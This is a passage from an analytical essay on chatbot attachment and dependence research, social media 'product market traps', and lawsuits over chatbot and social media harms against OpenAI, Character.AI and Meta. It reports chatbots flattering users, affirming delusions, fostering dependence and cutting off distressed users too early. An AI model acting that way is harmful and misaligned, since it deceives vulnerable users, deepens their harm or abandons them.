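Among the daily users, the appeal of the warm versions faded, but attachment grew. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Over the month, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot. By the end, people with warm versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship than people with cold ones. Among people who had a single conversation, warmth made no significant difference to that interest a month later.

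Kirk and colleagues also tracked each person's liking and wanting over the month. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which may be an early sign of dependence. Warm versions made this pattern more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When the warm version also discussed emotional matters instead of politics, there was one extra case for every 11 people.

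Growing attachment wouldn't be a problem if it improved people's lives, as a deepening friendship can. But the warm versions improved mood only briefly, and by less as the month went on, with no measurable gain in psychological or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This may be because discussing politics helped people rather than because discussing emotional topics harmed them, since those who discussed emotional topics daily fared no worse than people who had only one conversation.

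Kirk and colleagues found that, among people who used a chatbot daily, those randomly assigned a warmer version wanted more AI companionship afterwards. Goutbeek cites the research as evidence that people assigned to use AI more often came to want it more. That overstates the result, because people were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot once or daily. Those two groups belonged to separate trials and may have differed in other ways.

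Even that finding doesn't show that warmth increases actual use. The researchers fixed the schedule of conversations, so participants couldn't show attachment by staying longer or paying to continue. The one test of behaviour gave a mixed result. At the end of the month, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but overall, those with warm versions were no more likely to do this than those with cold ones.

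If wanting a chatbot does lead people to use it, a company could keep its attached users while satisfying them less. Conlon and Schwardmann could not have detected this in three-minute conversations. Their participants may have been right that extra flattery wasn't worth having, but we can infer little from that about what they would have chosen after a month of daily use.

### A product its users wish did not exist

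People can also depend on a product because everyone around them uses it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students carried on as usual. To encourage honest answers, the researchers explained that they would later draw a sum at random and offer it only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for.

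The researchers then varied what the other students would do. In one version, they would also ask the other participants at the same university to deactivate, and some presumably would. In another, every participant at the university would deactivate together, and students could name an amount they would need to receive or would pay for this to happen. The table gives the average answers.

| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
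|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The user, while others are asked to do the same | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants together, as valued by current users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants together, as valued by users and non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The usual economic measure compares using TikTok with giving it up while classmates keep using it, and by that measure four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user. When the alternative is that nobody at the university uses it, they are worth minus $24. Giving up TikTok alone is therefore $79 worse for the average user than giving it up with everyone else. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

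Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which many people use a product they would prefer did not exist. It is a collective action problem, because each user gains by staying on the platform but makes it harder for others to leave. When the researchers asked users who wished the platform did not exist why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out. It was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

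The evidence is stronger for some users than for others, since 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break with their friends more than a permanent end to the platform. College students may also fear missing out more than older adults do. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject.

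Still, the experiment undermines the common defence that people wouldn't use a popular product if they didn't benefit from it. It also shows that a company can increase demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of TikTok, which hides video comments from people without an account.

### Could chatbots create the same trap?

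People don't use ChatGPT to reach their friends, so they should lose about as much by giving it up alone as by giving it up together. In this respect a chatbot is more like a maps app, which Bursztyn and colleagues included for comparison. Only 5% of students wanted to live in a world without maps apps.

Products other than social networks can also become traps. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When product markets become collective traps* describes surveys in which 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves would have preferred a world without any such brands. People may buy them partly to keep up with others. Students could feel similar pressure to use chatbots if they feared that classmates who did would get better marks, even if they would all rather do without.

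That kind of pressure would explain why people use chatbots at all, but not why they choose harmful ones. A student who wants better marks has no reason to prefer a chatbot that praises weak essays. The pressure might even lead people to choose more accurate chatbots, as it does with business customers.

Companion chatbots could create a trap in which the loneliness they cause leads more people to use them. If enough people spent their evenings with a companion, their friends would have fewer people to see and might turn to companions too. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users weakly supports the first step, since intense users seemed to spend less time with other people. Goutbeek cites a survey in which 42% of high school students reported that they or a friend had used AI as a friend. But in Kirk and colleagues' British sample, only 8% used AI for companionship or emotional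 support every week. No study has yet shown that one person's use of a companion makes people without one lonelier.

Addiction can also trap users. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, report that many people spend more time on social media than they would like. They attribute about a third of all social media use to addiction, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). Addiction doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so it could trap chatbot users just as easily.

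Attachment can also make it painful to give up a chatbot, much as fear of missing out can make it painful to quit social media. This can help a company keep its customers, but unlike TikTok's hidden comments, attachment doesn't pressure non-users to join.

Researchers could find out which kind of trap exists by repeating Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment with companion chatbots. They would ask users how much money they would need to give up their companion for four weeks, first alone and then together with everyone they know. If users would need much less to give it up together, other people's use is part of why they stay. The researchers could also ask how much users would pay today for a limit on their own use next month. Users who would pay for a limit, but would need just as much to give up the companion together as alone, are struggling with their own attachment. Changing the one product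 they use could help them, even if everyone else carried on as before.

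## What can a lawsuit over one product change?

Redesigning a single chatbot could help the people who have become attached to it, and some injured users and bereaved families are suing to force such changes. American courts usually award money and leave the design to the company. Whether a lawsuit makes a chatbot safer therefore depends largely on how much the company expects to pay and how much the redesign would cost.

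### What a plaintiff has to prove

In an ordinary injury claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. The plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

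A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. Many courts use the risk-utility test, which weighs the danger of a design against its usefulness and the cost of a safer alternative. A sharp kitchen knife can injure its owner, but a blunt one would be useless, so sharpness isn't a defect. A handle that slips when wet probably is a defect if a better one would cost only a few cents more. Many states expect the plaintiff to propose the safer alternative. California's Supreme Court made these cases easier for plaintiffs in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once they show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

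A company can also be liable for failure to warn if it knew or should have known of a danger that users wouldn't expect, and didn't tell them. This rule seems to suit chatbots, since few people expect to become attached to one. But a company might meet its duty to warn without protecting many people. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, an open warning didn't make the chatbot significantly less persuasive.

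National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that the usual tests for a defective design fit language models poorly. A model has no single faulty part to replace, and correcting one kind of reply can make another kind worse. But companies keep their old models, which helps plaintiffs. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic update with the previous model in about a day. *DelusionEval* found fewer delusional replies from GPT-4 Turbo than from the later GPT-4o. When an older model behaved better, the company can't easily argue that a safer design was impossible, though it can argue that the older model was less useful.

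### When paying is cheaper than fixing

Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company $5 million a year and prevent $12 million of injury. Under the risk-utility test, the chatbot is defective without it. If every victim recovered their full losses, the company would pay $12 million a year without the safeguard, so adding it would save the company $7 million a year.

But suppose only a quarter of the victims can prove that the missing safeguard caused their injuries. The company then expects to pay $3 million. It saves $2 million a year by leaving the safeguard out, while its users bear the other $9 million of harm. The company may lose case after case and still have no financial reason to change the design. Leaving legal fees and bad publicity aside, adding the safeguard pays when

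share of losses that victims recover > cost of the safeguard ÷ injury it prevents

Here the threshold is 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%. Courts can make up for missing claims by awarding punitive damages. If successful plaintiffs received more than one and two-thirds times their losses, the company would expect to pay more than $5 million and would add the safeguard. But courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. A company would probably not have to pay them if it didn't know its training had produced a sycophantic model, though it might if it knew and kept selling the model.

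Even perfect enforcement would leave some harm uncompensated. Suppose a chatbot causes $20 million of injury, and a safeguard would prevent $12 million of it. Once the company adds the safeguard, the design may no longer be defective, in which case victims of the remaining $8 million can't recover for a design defect. The company therefore has a reason to add reasonable safeguards, but not to encourage people to use the chatbot less.

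### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, not to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court treated the physical book as a product but not the ideas in it, so the publisher wasn't strictly liable for errors in the text.

Megan Garcia's case raised the same question about a chatbot. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides on the law, her main allegation was that the service's personalised content contributed to his decision. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's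 factual claims are true and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her conclusion that Character.AI was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a legal guide, describes the decision as part of a wider trend in which courts look at how software works and how it is designed, instead of exempting it altogether.

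Conway's distinction is easy to apply to an age check or a memory feature but harder with sycophancy, because it consists of what a chatbot writes. The words "You're not crazy", which Ms. A read, are an expression. The model's tendency to write such words to a person losing touch with reality came from its training. Plaintiffs have a better chance under this ruling if they sue over the tendency and use the words as evidence of it.

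Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties later settled. No higher court reviewed the ruling, and no jury heard the evidence. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) treats the question of whether a chatbot is a product as still unsettled. That is reasonable, because other courts don't have to follow one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss.

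Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI in a California court. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn under strict liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, they can still argue that OpenAI was careless, including by shortening its safety tests. They also allege that OpenAI chose not to use its copyright-blocking technology in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they prove this, they can point to a safer alternative that OpenAI had already built.

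OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse doesn't always excuse a manufacturer. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in crashes, because crashes are foreseeable even though they aren't an intended use of a car. The Raines can argue that a teenager confiding in a friendly chatbot is just as foreseeable.

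### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined Raine with 11 other cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported combining them, while the Raines opposed it. In their petition, attached to San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fosters dependence through its memory, human-like manner, sycophancy, pressure to continue conversations and constant availability. The research trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the claim about a human-like manner better than the claim about memory.

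Only two of the eight cases in the original petition involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. A law that only kept children away from chatbots would not have protected most of the people in these cases.

The February order paused the cases until a new judge took over, and it barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. It didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it was defective. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided the merits of an injury claim against a chatbot company.

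Rulings in other cases have been procedural too. In December 2025 the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself after months of talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in federal court. The estate alleges that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him. His mother's estate is suing in the state proceedings. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause or dismiss the son's case in favour of the mother's. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that OpenAI might have known that a delusional user could hurt himself without knowing that he could kill someone else.

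In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A Florida federal court could therefore disagree with Conway's answer to the same question in Garcia's case.

### The states' lawsuits

State governments can avoid some of the difficulty of proving individual injuries. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in its own courts. Texas has sued too, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

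The main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted with violence or suicide. They cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent, but OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update describes sycophancy that nobody planned.

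Consumer protection laws generally let a state seek penalties for deceiving the public without proving that the deception injured a particular person. In the invented example, the company saved $2 million a year by leaving out the safeguard. A state penalty could make the safeguard worth adding if the expected amount exceeded those savings.

But a company can correct a false claim about safety by changing either the product or the claim. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers, it might answer part of the states' case without changing ChatGPT's replies. The states have tried to prevent this by asking for more than penalties. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works and stronger protections for users. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI, which is only distantly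 related to the injuries that chatbot users have described.

OpenAI responded that it had built age-specific protections that many rivals lack. It also said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This position suits OpenAI as a defendant, but it also follows from the market explanation. Even if all eight states won, the resulting orders would bind OpenAI but not Google or Character.AI.

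### A verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest precedent tested in court involves social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

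The verdict shows that a jury can blame a platform's design for psychological harm. The claim was for negligence, so the verdict doesn't show that software is a product. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected strict liability claims against the platforms but let the plaintiffs argue negligence. Chatbot plaintiffs who fail to convince a court that a chatbot is a product could also argue negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

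Six million dollars is a tiny sum for Meta, which took in about that much every 20 minutes in 2024. K.G.M.'s case mattered more as a bellwether, a trial that lawyers use to estimate what similar cases are worth. If the states suing Meta are right that hiding likes on Instagram would have cost it about $1.6 billion a year, Meta would have had to expect roughly 270 verdicts of this size a year before hiding them saved money. Thousands of claims are pending, so a total on that scale is conceivable. Meta has since settled with a large group of states. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the suits against OpenAI as extending the states' scrutiny from social media to AI.

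Chatbot companies may be easier to sue than social media companies were. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, argues that they have fewer defences. One reason is that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't easily cover replies written by a company's own model.

### One rule for every company

A lawsuit names particular companies, but it can change the whole market because the legal rule that decides it can apply to everyone who sells a chatbot. If courts held that a design which reinforces delusions is defective, OpenAI's rivals would have to expect similar claims, and their insurers would probably charge more or insist on safeguards. In the two-firm game, an expected penalty above 3 made both companies cautious as long as both faced it.

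Someone can blame competition and still want to sue over a product. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the effects of technology, has blamed dangerous chatbots on a "reckless race" for market share. She also took part in *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, the center's announcement welcoming Conway's ruling. If the race rewards companies for leaving out safeguards, making all of them pay for the injuries reduces the reward.

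The argument holds only if every company faces roughly the same expected cost, and often they won't. An uninsured start-up with $2 million in assets can't pay more than $2 million, however much harm it does, so it would never save money by adding the $5 million safeguard. Some companies are outside the practical reach of American courts. It is also unclear whom to sue over a model like Euryale, which volunteers made by modifying a model that anyone could download. Strong liability for large companies could even send the most attached users to sellers with little to lose.

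Companies may still respond long before any judgment. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how users reach emergency services. A year later it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter protections and parental controls. The timing suggests that lawsuits influenced the company, but newspapers and politicians were also pressing it, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effects of the lawsuits from those of the other pressures.

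### Harms that no plaintiff can prove

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 100 users of a chatbot would develop psychosis in a given year anyway, and a sycophantic design adds another 50. Each of the 150 patients has a 33% chance of being ill because of the design. If they have no other evidence, all 150 lose, and the company pays nothing to the 50 people it harmed. If the design had added 150 cases instead, each of the 250 patients would have a 60% chance, and all of them could win, including the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway.

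Real plaintiffs have chat logs as well as statistics. The logs record what the program wrote and when, which is more evidence than most products leave after an injury. The law doesn't require the chatbot to be the only cause of the harm, so lost sleep or an earlier illness doesn't automatically defeat a claim. But even complete logs can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. Ms. A's logs would be strong evidence that it encouraged her delusion and much weaker evidence that she would otherwise have stayed well.

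Small harms spread across many people are harder still to bring to court. Nobody is likely to sue because their partner spent evenings with a companion chatbot, or because a friend never apologised after a chatbot flattered them. Institutions affected by such harms have struggled too. Four school districts sued social media companies over pupils' mental health, claiming negligence and nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive their claims. Private lawsuits work best for severe injuries with a clear record, so companies have more reason to prevent those than a gradual loss of friends.

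### Free speech and slow courts

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, and OpenAI has invoked it in a lawsuit over the Florida State shooting. The widow of one victim has replied that the amendment can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In Garcia's case, Conway declined at that early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

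The defence has some force. If a company had to pay whenever its chatbot agreed with a belief that later proved harmful, it might stop the chatbot from discussing unusual religious or political ideas. Courts can reduce this danger by focusing on features that have little to do with opinions, such as age checks, break reminders and what happens when a user mentions suicide. Those features are also the easiest for a company to change. The most difficult cases are likely to concern sycophancy, where the harmful design is hardest to separate from the speech.

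Lawsuits also move more slowly than chatbots change. Federal courts combined the social media cases in 2022, and Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* lists the first state trial for January 2026. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in the same month that the judge combined the California cases about it, so any verdict will concern a retired model. Delay also makes payments cheaper. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $3 million payment due in five years costs it about $1.9 million today.

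Courts can act faster when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But the order affected only one account and didn't settle whether OpenAI was liable.

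A slow case can also uncover information that nobody else can get. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so they might learn whether a company measured users' emotional dependence and what it expected to lose by making its chatbot less agreeable. Other companies, regulators and customers could then use the evidence if it became public, but settlements often prevent that.

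### Chatbots that turn people away

Liability could make chatbots worse for people in distress. A company risks a lawsuit when a conversation leads to harm, but it earns little when one helps. Suppose conversations with distressed users bring those users $20 million of benefit a year, cause $2 million of injury and earn the company $1 million. If the company had to pay for all the injuries, it would lose $1 million by continuing, so it would refuse to talk to distressed people. They would avoid $2 million of injury but lose $20 million of benefit. If only a quarter of victims could prove their cases, the company would expect to pay $500,000 and would continue. Weak enforcement can therefore keep companies from refusing to help these users, even though it also gives them less reason to add useful safeguards.

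This danger is realistic. Sterna and colleagues judged that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a simulated user away too early. In their allegation about copyright, the Raines point to a safeguard that blocks content. Some people who lost access to a sympathetic chatbot would have nobody else to talk to.

But the risk-utility test includes those benefits. A court that applied it properly would compare the lives a cut-off might save with the harm to everyone else whose conversation it ended. A design that abruptly cut off suicidal users could itself be defective. Companies also have better options than refusing. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm and violence far more often than GPT-4 Turbo did, and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help to a simulated user without ending the conversation.

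A jury will hear from the family of someone who died, but probably not from people who feel better because a chatbot kept talking to them, so the company has to present those users' side. OpenAI can estimate from its records how many people a stricter cut-off would turn away, and a defendant in its position has good reason to produce those records.

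## What happens when only one company has to change?

On 6 August 2026 a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram, while TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat carried on as before. Less than three weeks later, Meta settled with most other American states on terms that become stricter if its rivals accept similar ones. Both cases are mainly about social media, although the New Mexico judge also made some orders about chatbots. In each, the parties had to address a harm that several competitors cause together, but only Meta was in court.

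### Treating harm as pollution

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the court held two trials. In the first, a jury decided that Meta had misled people about the dangers of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations, based on how many people under 18 had used the platforms because they lacked proper information. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In the second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance by interfering with rights the public shares.

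In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Biedscheid quotes a standard example of the difference between private and public harm. Pollution that only deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of a stream's water isn't a public nuisance for that reason alone. It becomes a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a navigable stream, because everybody loses the right to fish there.

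Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what Judge Biedscheid could order. They argued that he could make a factory stop its emissions and repair the damage, but couldn't close it or stop it from making its goods. Biedscheid agreed, and treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its goods, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

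The damage had spread to services the public relies on. A psychiatrist testified that children in crisis slept in emergency room hallways until a psychiatric bed became free. School staff described losing hours to problems that began on Instagram, and investigators received dozens of reports a month of people blackmailing children there with sexual images. Much of this would fall outside an injury lawsuit. The state could rely on evidence about the whole population, so it didn't have to show which particular child would otherwise have stayed well.

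Meta argued that other companies, and hardships such as poverty and violence, also harmed the state's teenagers. Biedscheid accepted both points and still held Meta liable. Under New Mexico law, a cause doesn't have to be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it contributes and has a significant link to it. He was persuaded by a California case about lead paint, in which the court held that a manufacturer couldn't escape liability just because others had contributed too.

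How much social media contributed is open to dispute. One of the state's experts estimated that, among New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern, 21% wouldn't have had it without social media. He used a survey of pupils and adjusted for other recorded differences between them. But unhappiness may also lead children to use social media more, and a survey can't completely rule this out. Meta's experts testified that research hadn't definitively shown social media to cause mental illness, but Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence.

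The 21% also covers every platform, and Meta's are not the most popular. According to a 2024 Pew survey cited in the judgment, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57% used TikTok and 50% used Instagram. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied partly on school staff, who said Instagram caused them the most trouble.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but he cut it to five years. He also reduced the amount to reflect Meta's market share, so other companies' contributions to the damage lowered Meta's bill without excusing it. Those companies' share will remain unpaid unless the state recovers it from them.

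### What the judge ordered

For five years, Meta must follow new rules for users under 18 in New Mexico. It can't send most push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours, and it can't recommend a teenager's account to an adult who isn't already connected to them. It must also limit each teenager to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

That limit averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. Trial evidence indicated that the heaviest 1% of Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month. The limit would cut their use by more than a third, but a teenager who spends two and a half hours a day on Instagram could continue as before.

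Biedscheid also ordered Meta to stop minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such conversations with minors. Meta had expressed what he called "exasperated surprise" that people weren't using the chatbots as instructed. He said the company should have expected this. OpenAI makes an argument about misuse similar to Meta's in the Raine case, but a New Mexico trial judge's view doesn't bind the court in California.

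The chatbot order doesn't mention sycophancy, memory or emotional dependence. A Meta chatbot could flatter a lonely 15-year-old every evening without breaking the order, as long as the conversation never became romantic or sexual.

Some of the other orders replace an option with a default. Meta had left users to choose whether to hide like counts, but in New Mexico it must now hide them for every teenager unless a parent agrees to show them. Biedscheid also found that Meta's reports on harmful content did too little to inform people. Users could reach the reports only by opening a menu, choosing "help" and then finding the community guidelines. He ordered the company to show teenagers a banner linking to safety information at least once a week.

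A company can offer a safeguard for years without protecting many people if they have to find it and switch it on. Suppose an optional reminder to take a break halves the screen time of everyone who uses it, but only one teenager in a hundred switches it on. If those teenagers previously had average screen time, total screen time falls by 0.5%. Now suppose the reminder is on by default and 60% of teenagers leave it on. If it works equally well for them, total screen time falls by 30%. It would probably work less well for people who hadn't chosen it, but even a much smaller effect on each person could do more good overall.

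### What the judge refused

Biedscheid refused several changes that might have reduced harm more. The state wanted strict age checks for the youngest users and changes to infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts as the user reaches the end, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. He ordered no changes to either feature, though he agreed that both, along with like counts and notifications, made the platforms very hard for many teenagers to stop using.

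One reason was that only Meta was before the court. Biedscheid wrote that making it hard to sign up for Instagram but not TikTok would be unfair to Meta and could amount to shutting down its business. He also thought it would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms". Banning infinite scroll and autoplay on Meta's platforms alone risked unreasonably damaging its ability to compete, so he left those features to legislators and regulators, who could bind the whole industry.

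He had other reasons too. A federal privacy law restricts what companies can collect from children under 13, including the data Meta would need to recognise them. Infinite scroll and autoplay affect how people see other users' posts, so an order about them might have violated the First Amendment or Section 230. He rejected the state's request that Meta redesign its recommendation algorithm partly because the request was too vague, and he gave the same reason for refusing to appoint an independent safety monitor. Some of these requests would probably have failed even if every platform had been in court.

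Still, concern for Meta's competitive position shaped the result. Biedscheid largely adopted Meta's own proposals on addiction and age checks, though he called the outcome on age checks "far from ideal or sufficient". A judge who worries about driving users to competitors will be most reluctant to order the changes that users would notice most. If those changes would also do the most to reduce compulsive use, then the stronger the competition, the less an order against one company will reduce it.

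The judgment combines two concerns that can lead to different conclusions: Meta's loss of users and whether those users would be any safer. Meta loses the same advertising revenue whether a teenager leaves Instagram to sleep or to open TikTok, but she is better off sleeping. Biedscheid called the move to other platforms "predictable" but cited no measurement of how many teenagers would make it.

### Where restricted users go

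Restricting one product can reduce harm even if many of its users go elsewhere. Suppose a rule removes some of the hours people spend on a product, *d* is the share of those hours that moves to a rival, and *r* is how harmful an hour with the rival is compared with an hour on the original. Then

share of the harm removed = 1 − *d* × *r*

If 60% of the lost hours move to an equally harmful rival, the rule removes 40% of the harm those hours were causing. If the rival is twice as harmful, the harm rises by 20%. In predicting that age checks would "merely" shift users, the judge in effect assumed that *d* and *r* are both close to 1.

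In late November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, after limiting them to two hours a day. Rival companion chatbots and general chatbots remained available, so the change should have been a good test of what happens when only one company has to change. A year later, no published study appears to have established whether those teenagers moved to another chatbot, lied about their age or spent the time on something else.

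The age limit would make switching to rival chatbots fairly easy to study with phone-use records, because 17-year-olds lost access and 18-year-olds kept it. If use of rivals then rose among 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds, the difference would be a good estimate of how many had moved. The estimate would be somewhat too low for those who actually lost access, because some 17-year-olds will have got past the age check and stayed.

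Teenagers may switch between chatbots more easily than between social networks, because chatbots lack network effects. Attachment to a particular character makes switching less likely, since someone who misses that character may not want another. But attachment could also lead that person to look for the closest substitute, which might be a less careful company's product.

A rule for one social network has an advantage that a rule for one chatbot mostly lacks, because it applies to all of the network's young users together. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, students minded giving up a platform less when everyone around them gave it up too. A teenager who is locked out of Instagram at night misses less if her friends are also locked out. Restricting one company can therefore ease the collective action problem among users, though the problem among companies remains.

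### A settlement that depends on competitors

The larger case began with lawsuits that a group of states filed in 2023. Four of them took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026, and the company settled on 26 August, less than ten days after the trial began. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, counts 51 attorneys general in the settlement, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico did not join, Texas settled separately for $1 billion, and Florida is still suing.

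The terms of Meta's settlement with the states apply whatever its competitors do. Meta guaranteed the states $12 billion over ten years, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). That averages $1.2 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's revenue in 2024. The company also agreed to block teenagers' access at night by default, hide their like counts, mute notifications during school hours and let them choose a feed in date order instead of a personalised one. PPC Land reports that Meta will also block teenagers from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day.

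Meta will pay roughly another $5 billion, lengthen the night-time block and reduce the daily limit if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists three ways the competitors can meet the condition on restrictions: settle with the states, become subject to laws that impose the same duties, or comply voluntarily and let someone verify it. The states therefore have a financial reason to support new laws as well as to sue.

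Two further clauses keep the terms in line with other deals. If Meta agrees to stricter rules with one of the states, all the others get them within 30 days. If a competitor later gets better terms from a state for comparable claims, that state must offer Meta the same terms.

The settlement also allows for teenagers moving to a new app. If a new app attracts at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it, for four months in a row, Meta can argue that the industry no longer follows the same rules. The condition for the extra payments and stricter limits could then fail. But the new app has to work much like the existing platforms, and a companion chatbot probably doesn't. If teenagers spent their evenings with a chatbot instead of on Instagram, the settlement would probably still treat the industry as fully covered.

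Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the day the parties filed it. According to the Daily Journal, she largely supported it but asked how likely the extra payments were to ever fall due.

### Have the competitors agreed?

As of early December 2026, the condition doesn't appear to have been met. On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Neither company responded to Fortune's request for comment, and YouTube and Snap don't appear to have reached matching agreements with the states since.

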